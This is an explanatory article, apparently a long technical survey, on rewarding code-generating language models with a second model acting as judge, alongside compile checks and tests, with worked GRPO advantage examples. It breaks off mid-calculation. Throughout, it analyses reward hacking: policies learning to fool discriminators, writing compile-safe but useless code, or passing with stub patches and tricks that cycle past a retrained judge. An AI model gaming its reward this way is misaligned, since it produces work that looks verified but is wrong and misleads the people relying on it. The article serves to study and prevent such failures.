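# Using a second language model to reward generated code in reinforcement learning, and how far its feedback can be trusted

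## What does it mean to let a second model reward code?

A large language model learns to write code mostly by learning to predict the next token, a short unit of text, in a large amount of existing code. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring programs more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

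In code generation, the reward usually comes from running each program against tests. A second language model can also supply the reward, alone or together with a compiler, as in RLCF (2023). Any second model whose output enters the policy's reward is a judge. A judge needs only text, so it can score code that has no tests. It can also be wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

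### One training step

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues published HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with tests. One of them asks for the sum of the odd numbers that sit in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. The list [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, because 5 and 7 are odd and sit in positions 0 and 2. The problem text has two more examples: [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] gives 9 and [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 0. Suppose that the reference code, the known solution, is this line:

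`return sum(lst[i] for i in range(len(lst)) if i % 2 == 0 and lst[i] % 2 == 1)`

Suppose also that the policy samples four programs:

- The loop walks through every second element and adds the odd ones to a running total. It is correct and looks little like the reference.
- The near copy repeats the reference with one digit changed, `i % 2 == 1`, and so adds up the wrong positions.
- The broken copy is the reference without its last bracket. It does not parse.
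- The remainder bug takes every second element and checks for oddness with `math.fmod(x, 2) == 1`. For −3 that function returns −1, so the program skips negative odd numbers. It still gets all three examples right.

Each program now gets a reward, say 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient turns rewards into a change in the policy's parameters θ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the update in roughly this form:

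$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the problem, y is a program, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y when given x. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better the program did than expected. The update makes the program more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The formula is the same whether the reward came from tests or from a judge, so a mistaken reward has the same effect on the policy as a correct reward of the same value.

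The two common algorithms calculate the expected reward differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come. The advantage compares the actual reward with that prediction. The value function only predicts the reward and does not set it, so it is not a judge. PPO also clips its updates. With a typical setting, making a token more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain in that round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

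For a language model the value function is usually about as large as the policy itself. It is also hard to train, since the reward tends to arrive only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

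If the tests for the odd-number problem include a list with a negative odd number, only the loop passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the loop and −0.58 for each of the others. If the tests are just the three printed examples, the program with the remainder bug passes too. Both programs then get an advantage of +1, so the training step reinforces the buggy program as strongly as the correct one.

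When every program in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved the odd-number problem with probability 0.17 per attempt, so a group of four would contain no correct program about 47% of the time. On another HumanEval problem its probability was 0.005, so even a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, would contain no correct program about 73% of the time. Those figures are from 2021, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports success rates above 95% on HumanEval for later models, but the same problem arises on harder tasks. One remedy is partial credit. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) gives −1 for code that does not compile, −0.6 for a crash, and otherwise −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests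 passed. A program that passes three tests out of four gets 0.675.

Most set-ups also penalise drift from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token. GRPO puts it in the training objective instead, so it doesn't affect the comparison within the group. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that without the penalty, a policy can drift into incoherent text that exploits flaws in the reward. The penalty limits how far a bad reward can move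 the policy but doesn't correct the reward itself.

### What each source of reward can establish

The four programs separate the usual sources of reward fairly well.

| Program | Correct? | Compile check | Three example tests | Tests with a negative odd number | Likeness to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Low |
| Near copy | No | Pass | Fail | Fail | Very high |
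| Broken copy | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Very high |
| Remainder bug | No | Pass | Pass | Fail | Moderate |

A compile check establishes that code parses or compiles, and that is all. A function that returns 0 for every list would pass it.

Tests establish much more, since a failed test, if the test itself is right, proves the program wrong. Passing proves only that the program handles the tested inputs, and HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *CodeRL* (2022), an early system for training code models on test results, notes that programs that pass the example tests can still fail hidden tests that cover corner cases. Its reward was −1.0 for a compile error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1.0 for passing every test. It also trained a smaller model, a critic, to predict those outcomes, and used the predictions to spread the reward over individual tokens.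 The critic learned from test results, so the system still needed tests.

That need is a real constraint. Chen and colleagues note that few organisations fully practise test-driven development, where programmers write the tests before the code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) adds that test-based scoring depends heavily on the quality of the tests and works only for code that can run. Much code cannot run on its own. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, identifies several areas where rewards based on running code are hard to obtain. Code completion often produces fragments, execution signals for security flaws are often weak or absent, and the tests of a whole repository can be expensive to run. Running a model's code also requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program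 can do no damage. The case for a judge is that it could turn a large stock of untested code into training problems.

An easier substitute is to measure how closely the program resembles the reference. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a system called PPOCoder. It used CodeRL's four-level scale when tests existed, and otherwise gave a program +1 for compiling and −1 for failing to compile. PPOCoder added two matching scores to either signal. One measured the share of the reference's syntax sub-trees that reappear in the new program, and the other measured how closely data flow between variables matched in the two programs.

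A problem usually has many correct solutions, and the reference is only one of them. The near copy differs from the reference by a single digit, and nearly all of its syntax tree matches, while the correct loop matches far less. Chen and colleagues checked this on real samples with BLEU, a score for overlapping runs of words. On four randomly chosen problems, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. CodeBLEU adds extra weight for keywords, a syntax-tree match and a data-flow match. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses it to monitor training stability and never to choose between models, which seems to be about as far as it should be trusted.

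Resemblance to a reference program can still be a useful training signal. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards for diffusion code models, which refine a whole program over several passes rather than writing it strictly from left to right. Training was more stable with rewards that didn't require running the code than with rewards based on test results. Similarity worked better on easier problems, while static checks, which inspect code without running it, worked better on harder ones. This may be because easy problems have fewer sensible solutions, so a correct program is more likely to look like the reference. It is unclear whether the result carries over to ordinary language models.

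### The kinds of judge

A good judge would accept the loop, reject the near copy and detect the remainder bug's effect on negative numbers. But its verdict is a prediction of how the code would behave, made without running it. The reliability of that prediction depends on the judge's training and the information it receives.

- A discriminator learns to tell the policy's code from reference code. Its training needs no tests and no human labels, because the origin of every program is already on record. But origin is not correctness. A correct program in an unusual style may still look like the policy's work.
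- A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions to return a verdict or a score. With the reference code in its prompt, its task is a comparison: do these two programs do the same thing?
- A reference-free judge gets the problem and the answer but no known solution, so it has to work out the right behaviour as well as check for it. It can be a prompted model or a specially trained one.
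- A reward model learns to output a numerical score. One recipe uses pairs of answers and the loss −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1; minimising it pushes the better answer's score above the worse one's. Another recipe trains on single answers with the label "correct" or "incorrect".

These categories overlap. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026) is a reference-free judge that is also trained. It writes a critique, gives a score between 0 and 1, and learns from the policy's latest output so that it can keep up with the policy's current mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks concern chat, so this is weak evidence about code.

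A judge might help even where tests exist. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) shows two different programs for the n-th Fibonacci number that earn the same full reward from tests, and suggests, as a hypothetical, that a trained critic could learn to prefer the better one. However, *CodeScaler* (2026), which proposes a reward model to replace tests altogether, reports that earlier attempts to do so struggled to match test-based training and often suffered from instability and reward hacking. Masud and colleagues advise using execution wherever tests are available, which leaves a judge of correctness mainly for cases without usable tests. They would keep learned preferences for secondary goals, preferably only for programs that already pass.

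### Counting errors and successes

A judge can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. The true-positive rate is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts.

Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and Codex writes 1,000 programs for the odd-number problem. At a success probability of 0.17, about 170 are correct and 830 are wrong. The judge accepts 153 of the correct programs and 83 of the wrong ones, so about a third of the programs it rewards are wrong. On the problem with a success probability of 0.005, only about 5 programs in 1,000 are correct. The judge accepts four or five of those and roughly 100 wrong ones, so nearly all the programs it rewards are wrong. The judge's error rates are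 the same on both problems, but Codex writes far fewer correct programs for the harder one.

To find out whether training worked, researchers usually report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. With 10 programs of which 2 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. On HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, while a hundred samples per problem contained a correct program for 70.2% of them.

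Pass@k misses any bug that its tests miss. If no test contains a negative odd number, code with the remainder bug counts as a success. The choice of k also matters. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but did not raise pass@k. The policy had become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, with little sign that it could solve new ones.

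## How did the 2023 compiler-and-judge method work?

Reinforcement Learning from Compiler Feedback (RLCF) rewards a program in two stages. A compiler first checks the program without running it. If the program passes, a discriminator scores it against reference code. Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) designed the method for code that has no tests. They described it in *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, which they later revised and retitled *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*. Coarse-tuning is their name for an extra training phase between general pre-training and fine-tuning on a particular task.

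If the reward comes only from a compile check, a policy can avoid every error by ending the program immediately. The discriminator is meant to give such programs low scores.

### From a program to a reward

Jain and colleagues trained on CodeNetJava, a collection of 75,000 Java programs that solve about 250 problems. They picked a random point inside one of a program's methods and hid the rest of that method. The policy had to write the missing code from the problem description and the code up to that point. The hidden code served as the reference.

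A routine that the revised paper calls the grounding function then turned the policy's answer into a reward:

1. The policy writes its whole answer. Most compilers cannot check code one token at a time, so the checks have to wait.
2. The Java compiler checks the result, with a plug-in called ErrorProne that looks for further mistakes. Another tool looks for variables that the code declares but never uses.
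3. If these checks find an error, the function cuts the answer at the first one and returns the shortened answer with a reward of −1. The discriminator never sees it.
4. If they find no error, the discriminator compares the answer with the reference. Its score, between −1 and 1, becomes the reward.

One training problem asks for a diner's total satisfaction after a buffet. CodeT5, one of the policies, wrote a loop containing `sum += B[a[i]]`, although the program never declares `B` or `a`. The reward function cut the answer off right after `sum += B` and scored the truncated answer −1. The rest of the answer, which uses the undeclared `a` again, received no score.

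Cutting the answer puts the penalty next to the mistake. This matters because Jain and colleagues combined PPO with Generalised Advantage Estimation, a formula that passes a reward back to earlier tokens with less and less weight. With their settings (a discount γ of 0.99 and a smoothing factor λ of 0.95), the direct weight halves about every 11 tokens. A penalty at the end of a 200-token answer would have almost no direct weight at token 50, so the policy would depend on the value function to link the penalty to a mistake there.

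The reported error location is still approximate. If a program calls `content.append(...)` and `content` has no such method, the compiler reports the error at `append`, but the real mistake may be the type the program gave `content` many lines earlier. The compiler can establish only that something went wrong at or before that point.

### How the discriminator compares two programs

The discriminator uses CodeBERT, a pre-trained network that turns a piece of code into a list of numbers. A small extra network turns that list into a single score s, which is higher when the code looks more like reference code. If y′ is the policy's answer and y is the reference, the discriminator returns

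$$g(x, y', y) = \tanh\big(s(x, y') - s(x, y)\big)$$

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the policy's answer scores 1.2 and the reference scores 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and the policy gets a reward of tanh(0.5), or about 0.46. If the scores were swapped, the reward would be about −0.46, and if they were equal, it would be 0. Since tanh never reaches −1, any answer that compiles gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. The margin can be tiny, though, as a difference of −3 gives a reward of about −0.995.

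The same network scores both programs with the same weights. Swapping the programs therefore changes only the sign of the result, and any constant that the network adds to its scores cancels out in the subtraction. The discriminator can't learn to favour the first program, as a judge that reads both in one prompt can, because its input doesn't show which program is first, so its training doesn't need to shuffle the order.

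Comparing generated code with reference code is a weaker check here than it sounds, because the discriminator scores each program separately, alongside the problem. It therefore cannot check step by step whether the two programs do the same thing. For a given problem, the generated program's score is compared with a reference score that stays the same as long as the discriminator does not change.

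Jain and colleagues tried to make the scores depend less on surface form. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained CodeBERT to place two solutions to the same problem close together and solutions to different problems further apart. CodeNetJava suited this training because it has many solutions to each problem. However, because the contrasting examples all came from other problems, the training taught CodeBERT to recognise which problem a program belongs to, and probably did little to help it tell a correct solution from a nearly correct one.

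The paper illustrates the scores with a problem about right-angled triangles. The reference reads three side lengths in a loop, sorts them and tests whether a² + b² = c². CodeGen, another policy, read the three numbers one by one and wrote the equation the other way round, and the discriminator gave it a score of +1. CodeT5 wrote nested conditions that make no sense as a test for right angles, and got a score below 0. As printed, that answer also assigns to an undeclared variable, so it is unclear how it passed the compile check. Telling a good answer from nonsense is easy. The remainder bug in the odd-number problem, which affects only negative numbers, would be much harder to catch, and Jain and colleagues don't show a case like it.

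### The training loop and the drift penalty

Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy learns to predict the reference code in CodeNetJava, token by token, over five passes through the data. The discriminator then trains on pairs, each containing a reference and an answer sampled from that policy, and learns to score the policy's answer below the reference.

Reinforcement learning then runs for 150,000 episodes. In each one the policy answers a prompt, the grounding function returns a reward, and PPO updates the policy and its value function. Every token also carries its share of the drift penalty:

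$$r_j = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'_j \mid x, y'_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'_j \mid x, y'_{<j})}$$

Here y′_j is the j-th token of the answer and y′_{<j} is everything before it. The weight β starts at 0.1 and changes during training. At that starting value, a token that has become twice as likely reduces the reward by about 0.07. Seven such tokens reduce it by about 0.49, enough to cancel the reward of 0.46 in the example above. The policy can therefore gain from a higher discriminator score only if its token probabilities don't change very much.

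Jain and colleagues ran the method in two forms, one that kept the discriminator fixed during reinforcement learning and one that retrained it on each new batch of answers so that it could adapt as the policy changed. Researchers call the second form adversarial training because each model's success counts as the other's failure. The main results use the retrained version.

### Results on Java problems

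The policies were CodeGen with 350 million parameters, CodeT5 with 770 million and GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. After RLCF, each was still a general Java model, so Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it on part of a benchmark and tested it on the rest. The main benchmark was Mostly Basic Java Problems (MBJP), which has 966 short problems with three tests each. The table gives percentages with and without RLCF, after the same fine-tuning.

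| Policy | Compiles at first attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350M | 60.68 → 71.82 | 4.54 → 5.08 | 11.34 → 13.40 |
| CodeT5, 770M | 56.44 → 62.68 | 4.17 → 6.32 | 9.27 → 16.49 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 44.42 → 53.10 | 1.88 → 2.03 | 7.21 → 10.82 |

All three models improved on every measure, but the gains in correctness varied a lot. It helps to convert the percentages into numbers of problems, though the paper doesn't give the size of the MBJP test set. A test set of 194 problems, about a fifth of the 966, fits every pass@100 figure in the table. The paper describes an "80-20 testing/fine-tuning split", which read literally would mean about 773 test problems, but no whole number of problems out of 773 gives 11.34%. The same conversion works for MathQA, a second benchmark, which has 942 test problems according to the paper.

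On that reading, CodeGen went from solving 22 problems to solving 26, GPT-2 from 14 to 21, and CodeT5 from 18 to 32. A count of 22 out of 194 has a standard error of about 4.4 problems, so CodeGen's gain of four is weak evidence of improvement. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests, because both versions were tested on the same problems, but the tables give no error bars. CodeT5's gain of 14 is much harder to attribute to chance.

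Jain and colleagues say that programs that compiled and ran also became more likely to pass the tests. With one attempt per problem, this is true only for CodeT5. The share of compiling programs that are correct, calculated by dividing pass@1 by the compile rate, rose from 7.4% to 10.1% for CodeT5 but fell from 7.5% to 7.1% for CodeGen and from 4.2% to 3.8% for GPT-2. Dividing by the share of programs that run without crashing gives the same pattern. CodeGen and GPT-2 produced more correct programs mainly because more of their programs compiled.

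MathQA helps separate the two effects. It consists of arithmetic word problems with solutions so simple that nearly every program compiles. RLCF still raised pass@1 there, from 18.21% to 18.82% for CodeGen, from 10.28% to 12.69% for CodeT5 and from 3.26% to 7.71% for GPT-2. Jain and colleagues point out that better compiling can't explain those gains. With a hundred attempts per problem, the gains were small. CodeT5, for example, solved about 303 problems instead of 298.

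They also tried a Java version of HumanEval with 161 problems, this time without fine-tuning on the benchmark. By the same arithmetic, the number of problems solved in a hundred attempts rose from 18 to 22 for CodeGen, from 18 to 19 for CodeT5 and from 12 to 22 for GPT-2. CodeT5 gained most on MBJP but least on HumanEval, so it is hard to say which kind of model benefits most.

### What each part contributed

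RLCF adds more Java training, a compile check, a discriminator and reinforcement learning together. The ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part, suggest how much each part matters. All figures in the table are percentages on MBJP.

| Extra training before fine-tuning | CodeGen compile rate | CodeGen pass@1 | CodeT5 pass@1 | CodeT5 pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.68 | 4.54 | 4.17 | 9.27 |
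| Java code, no rewards | 66.18 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 11.85 |
| Compile-only reinforcement learning | 72.39 | 3.62 | 4.15 | 12.88 |
| RLCF, fixed discriminator | 70.02 | 5.04 | 6.60 | 16.49 |
| RLCF, retrained discriminator | 71.82 | 5.08 | 6.32 | 16.49 |

Ordinary training on Java code, with no reward, took CodeGen to 5.20% at pass@1, slightly higher than RLCF's 5.08%. Java training alone could therefore explain CodeGen's gain at one attempt. RLCF was ahead only with more attempts, solving 26 problems when allowed a hundred attempts at each, compared with 22 for ordinary training. The evidence for RLCF is stronger with CodeT5, where Java training accounts for about half a point of the gain at pass@1 and RLCF adds another 1.6 points. The MathQA ablation in the first version compares only the fixed and the retrained discriminator, so extra Java training might also explain part of the MathQA gains.

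CodeGen had its highest compile rate but its lowest pass@1 when reinforcement learning rewarded it only for code that compiled. Of the programs that compiled, 5.0% were correct, compared with 7.5% before any extra training. This result would be expected if the model avoided errors by writing safe but useless code, and it supports the argument for a second source of reward.

That harm did not appear in CodeT5, whose pass@1 barely moved and whose pass@100 rose from 9.27% to 12.88%. The compile-only run was also an adaptation of CodeRL, the earlier system that learns from test results, rather than RLCF with the discriminator removed, so some of the difference may come from other features of CodeRL. Jain and colleagues also tried a supervised method, without reinforcement learning, that penalises the token where compilation fails. It gave CodeGen a pass@1 of 5.03%, almost the same as RLCF's,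 and a pass@100 of 12.88%, compared with RLCF's 13.40%.

A newer result suggests that static checks can work without a discriminator if the policy gets other help. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, diffusion code models trained on a static-check reward did better when they received hints based on syntax trees during training. The best version scored 68.9 on HumanEval. The hints may partly replace the discriminator by steering the policy towards sensible programs. But the study used a different kind of model, so its results can't establish what went wrong with CodeGen.

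The discriminator's own contribution to correctness is unknown, because no experiment reports pass rates without the compile check. The revised paper does show an example from a discriminator-only run, and its appendix plots how often various compile errors occurred.

There is better evidence that the quality of the judge matters. For CodeT5, Jain and colleagues compared their usual discriminator with one that had no training on the policy's answers before reinforcement learning began, keeping the rest of the method the same. With the untrained discriminator, pass@1 was 5.18% instead of 6.32%, and pass@100 was 13.40% instead of 16.49%, or 26 problems instead of 32. The compile rate was slightly higher, at 63.84% against 62.68%. Their explanation is that a discriminator without this training is easier to fool early on, so the policy is under less pressure to produce convincing programs.

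Retraining the discriminator during reinforcement learning made no clear difference. On MBJP, the fixed version scored slightly higher for CodeT5, and the two versions scored almost the same for CodeGen. On MathQA, the retrained version scored about one point higher at pass@1 for both models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty kept the policy so close to its starting point that the discriminator had little new to learn, or that adversarial training is difficult. Another possible explanation is the discriminator's learning rate, which during reinforcement learning was a twentieth of what it had been in earlier training, so the discriminator may not have changed much.

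### Why a judge of origin might help, and when it would stop

A likely reason that a judge of origin made programs more correct is that the policies were weak. About 95% of their MBJP programs were wrong at the first attempt. If they were wrong about as often in training, "written by the policy" and "wrong" were nearly the same label, so a discriminator that learned one would learn much of the other.

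This would change as the policy improved. If 80% of the policy's programs were correct, a discriminator that could always tell them from reference code would still penalise them all. Four out of five penalties would then fall on correct programs, usually for reasons of style. Every program would also get about the same low score, so the policy would have nothing to learn from. The discriminator is useful only while it mistakes some programs for reference code and those programs tend to be the correct ones.

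The experiments can't show how well RLCF would work with stronger policies. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and none scored above 6.6% pass@1 on MBJP. Jain and colleagues describe the method as independent of programming language but tested it only on Java. They also trained only on standalone programs, because checking code that depends on other packages took too long.

### Later discriminators

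*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies an older idea to reasoning models: rewarding a policy for answers that pass as an expert's. Its method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. A discriminator, called a relativistic critic, reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side, reasons about them in words, and then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. One language model serves as both policy and discriminator, and GRPO trains it in both roles at once.

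RLCF's discriminator scored each program separately. A language model that reads both answers in one prompt avoids this limitation, but it can develop a preference for the answer in one position, which RLCF's symmetrical design protected against.

The tie option addresses a problem that RLCF left open. Once the policy is as good as the expert, a discriminator that must choose between them can only guess, so the reward becomes noise. In RARO's two mathematical tasks, the discriminator received 1 for identifying the expert, 0 for a wrong choice and 0.55 for a tie. Declaring a tie therefore gives it a higher expected reward whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy received 1 when the discriminator mistook its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. A policy that matches the expert can thus receive a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. After about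 150 training steps, the discriminator was declaring a tie in around 70% of cases.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems. A program can check the answers to both, which let the researchers compare RARO with training based on those checks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by models of different sizes. The first column of figures gives the best result among several methods that used the expert answers without a discriminator.

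| Task and model size | Best method without a discriminator | RARO | Reward from checking the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO came close to the answer check on Countdown but stayed 7 to 10 points behind it on DeepMath. Each training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps on Countdown to reach a similar accuracy, because the discriminator has to learn its own task before its rewards are useful.

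RARO's discriminator seems to have learned something about correctness, as well as how to tell expert answers from the policy's. Cai and colleagues used it to run knockout tournaments among 16 answers that the policy had written to the same question. None of these answers came from an expert, so the discriminator could not pick winners by who wrote them. For the 7B model on DeepMath, accuracy rose from 57.8% with a single answer to 68.4% with the tournament's winner.

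Retraining the discriminator mattered much more here than in RLCF, but it worked only if the discriminator also trained on a store of the policy's earlier attempts, which supplied half of its training answers. Without that store, the policy cycled through tricks. As the discriminator learned to detect the latest one, it stopped detecting an older one, and the policy went back to it. After about 300 steps the discriminator's rewards swung wildly, and it ended up declaring ties, which stopped the policy from learning. Accuracy for the 1.5B model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as imitating the expert answers. Removing the discriminator's written reasoning lowered accuracy to 35.9%. Removing the tie option lowered it to 38.6%, a drop that is hard to distinguish from chance because each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

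It is uncertain how well this would transfer to code. On DeepMath, the expert answer is a short final result such as "y = x", and a correct answer usually looks much like it, so imitating the expert is almost the same as being correct. Correct programs, however, can look very different from each other. On poetry, where many good answers exist, RARO beat the other training methods, but its rewards oscillated during training. Cai and colleagues suggest trying front-end software development next, but they report no experiments on code.

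*Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies a discriminator to code in a more limited role. The discriminator influences only how the policy solves a problem, while a verifier checks whether the solution works. The method, VARL, rewards the policy only for answers that pass the verifier and also look like human work to the discriminator. A prompted judge's reward can be restricted to verified answers in the same way. In bug fixing, a policy trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite the code, while one trained with VARL learned to make small, local edits like those of human programmers.

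The discriminator then needs to train only on answers that pass the verifier, since its score has no effect on the others. This avoids the problem with strong policies, because a correct answer in an unusual style no longer competes with wrong answers for the reward. The discriminator can still pick up on any statistical difference between human and model output, including length, word choice and formatting. *Right in the Right Way* warns that this can make training unstable and push the policy towards superficial imitation. Its remedy is to show the discriminator only selected features of an answer, such as the shape of an edit.

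*ExecuCritic* also retrains its critic as the policy changes, but it uses hidden tests instead of reference code. The policy and critic are small sets of weights added to one frozen network, so training the critic adds few parameters. Like VARL, it relies on an outside check of correctness, whereas RLCF was designed to work without one.

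## How are the judge's verdict and the compile check combined?

A compile check gives a program a score C, which is 1 if the program compiles and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that only accepts or rejects gives a score J, which is also 1 or 0. RLCF runs the compiler first and passes only programs that compile to its discriminator, but later systems combine the two signals in other ways. Each design below gives a reward of 1 when both checks pass and 0 when both fail, so the designs differ only in the reward they give when one check passes and the other fails.

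| Design | Reward | Compiles, but the judge rejects it | Judge accepts it, but it doesn't compile | Wrong, but compiles and the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5C + 0.5J | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compile first, judge second | 0.5C + 0.5CJ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge first, compile second | 0.5J + 0.5CJ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | CJ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the same in every row because a wrong program that compiles and gets past the judge receives the full reward under any formula. Neither signal shows that the program is wrong. The formula determines how much reward a program gets when one of the checks has caught it.

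### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, a program can fail one check completely and still earn the reward for the other. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) calls this a gradient leak. In its example, an output fails the verifier, but the judge gives it 0.4 for partial merit. With a judge weight of 0.5, the output earns 0.2. If the average reward in the group is below 0.2, which is likely on a hard problem, GRPO increases the probability of the broken output. The suggested remedy is a gate that sets the judge's score to zero whenever the output fails the verifier. Another option is to use the judge only to break ties between outputs that pass.

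The weights can also rank a program that fails its tests above one that passes. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) gives a weight of 0.2 to format, 0.3 to passing tests and 0.5 to code quality. Its quality score comes from an analysis tool, but the arithmetic would be the same with a judge. A program that fails every test can earn 0.7 from format and quality, while one that passes every test but has a quality score of 0.2 earns only 0.6.

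PPOCoder also uses a plain sum, but it has no judge and rewards resemblance to reference code instead. A program that doesn't compile loses 1 but can gain up to 1 from each of the two matching scores. If the parser can still read most of it, a broken program that otherwise matches the reference could therefore earn close to +1, as much as a compiling program that matches nothing. Shojaee and colleagues tried this reward on Python functions with the last 25 tokens missing. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, but the share that matched the original exactly only went from 42.61% to 42.63%. Average similarity to the original also barely changed, and they take this as a sign that the policy had not switched to trivial code. That seems fair, but the task had no tests, so it is unknown how many of the newly compiling completions were correct.

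A sum can work like a gate if the compile term is larger than the range of the judge's score, because every compiling program outranks every broken one. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to this for web pages written in React, a JavaScript library. Code that fails to compile or render gets a large penalty. Compiling code gains or loses smaller amounts from a linter, which looks for likely mistakes, and from two reference-free judges. Both judges are prompted versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One reads the code, and the other sees only the user's request and a screenshot, so clever-looking code can't influence its score.

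In GRPO, a very large penalty for failing to compile can make training reinforce programs that the judge rejected. Suppose a program scores −10 if it doesn't compile, and otherwise gets 1 or 0 from the judge. In a group of eight, the judge accepts three programs and rejects four, and one doesn't compile. The advantages are about +0.54 for the accepted programs, +0.25 for the rejected ones and −2.62 for the one that doesn't compile. The rejected programs get a positive advantage because the −10 lowers the group's average to below 0.

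### Gates and half rewards

A gate avoids this because it doesn't need a huge penalty. *BitsAI-Fix* (2025), a system that repairs errors reported by linters, sets the correctness part of the reward to zero if the patched code doesn't compile. Checking compilation first also saves money, since a compiler is usually much cheaper to run than a large judge.

It is harder to decide how much reward to give code that compiles but fails the judge's check. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, give it half the reward. They trained an agent on compile failures from an internal build system, with no tests available. A patch that doesn't compile gets 0. If it compiles, a prompted judge, Kimi-K2.5, compares it with a developer's repair that the researchers cut down to the necessary changes. The patch gets 1 if the two do the same thing and 0.5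 if they don't. A patch that comments out the failing line, or replaces a function with an empty stub, can therefore get 0.5.

Whether GRPO reinforces such a patch depends on the rest of the group. Suppose eight attempts earn 1, 1, 0.5 and five zeros. The mean is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is about 0.428, which gives these advantages:

$$\frac{1-0.3125}{0.428}\approx 1.60 \qquad \frac{0.5-0.3125}{0.428}\approx 0.44 \qquad \frac{0-0.3125}{0.428}\approx -0.73$$

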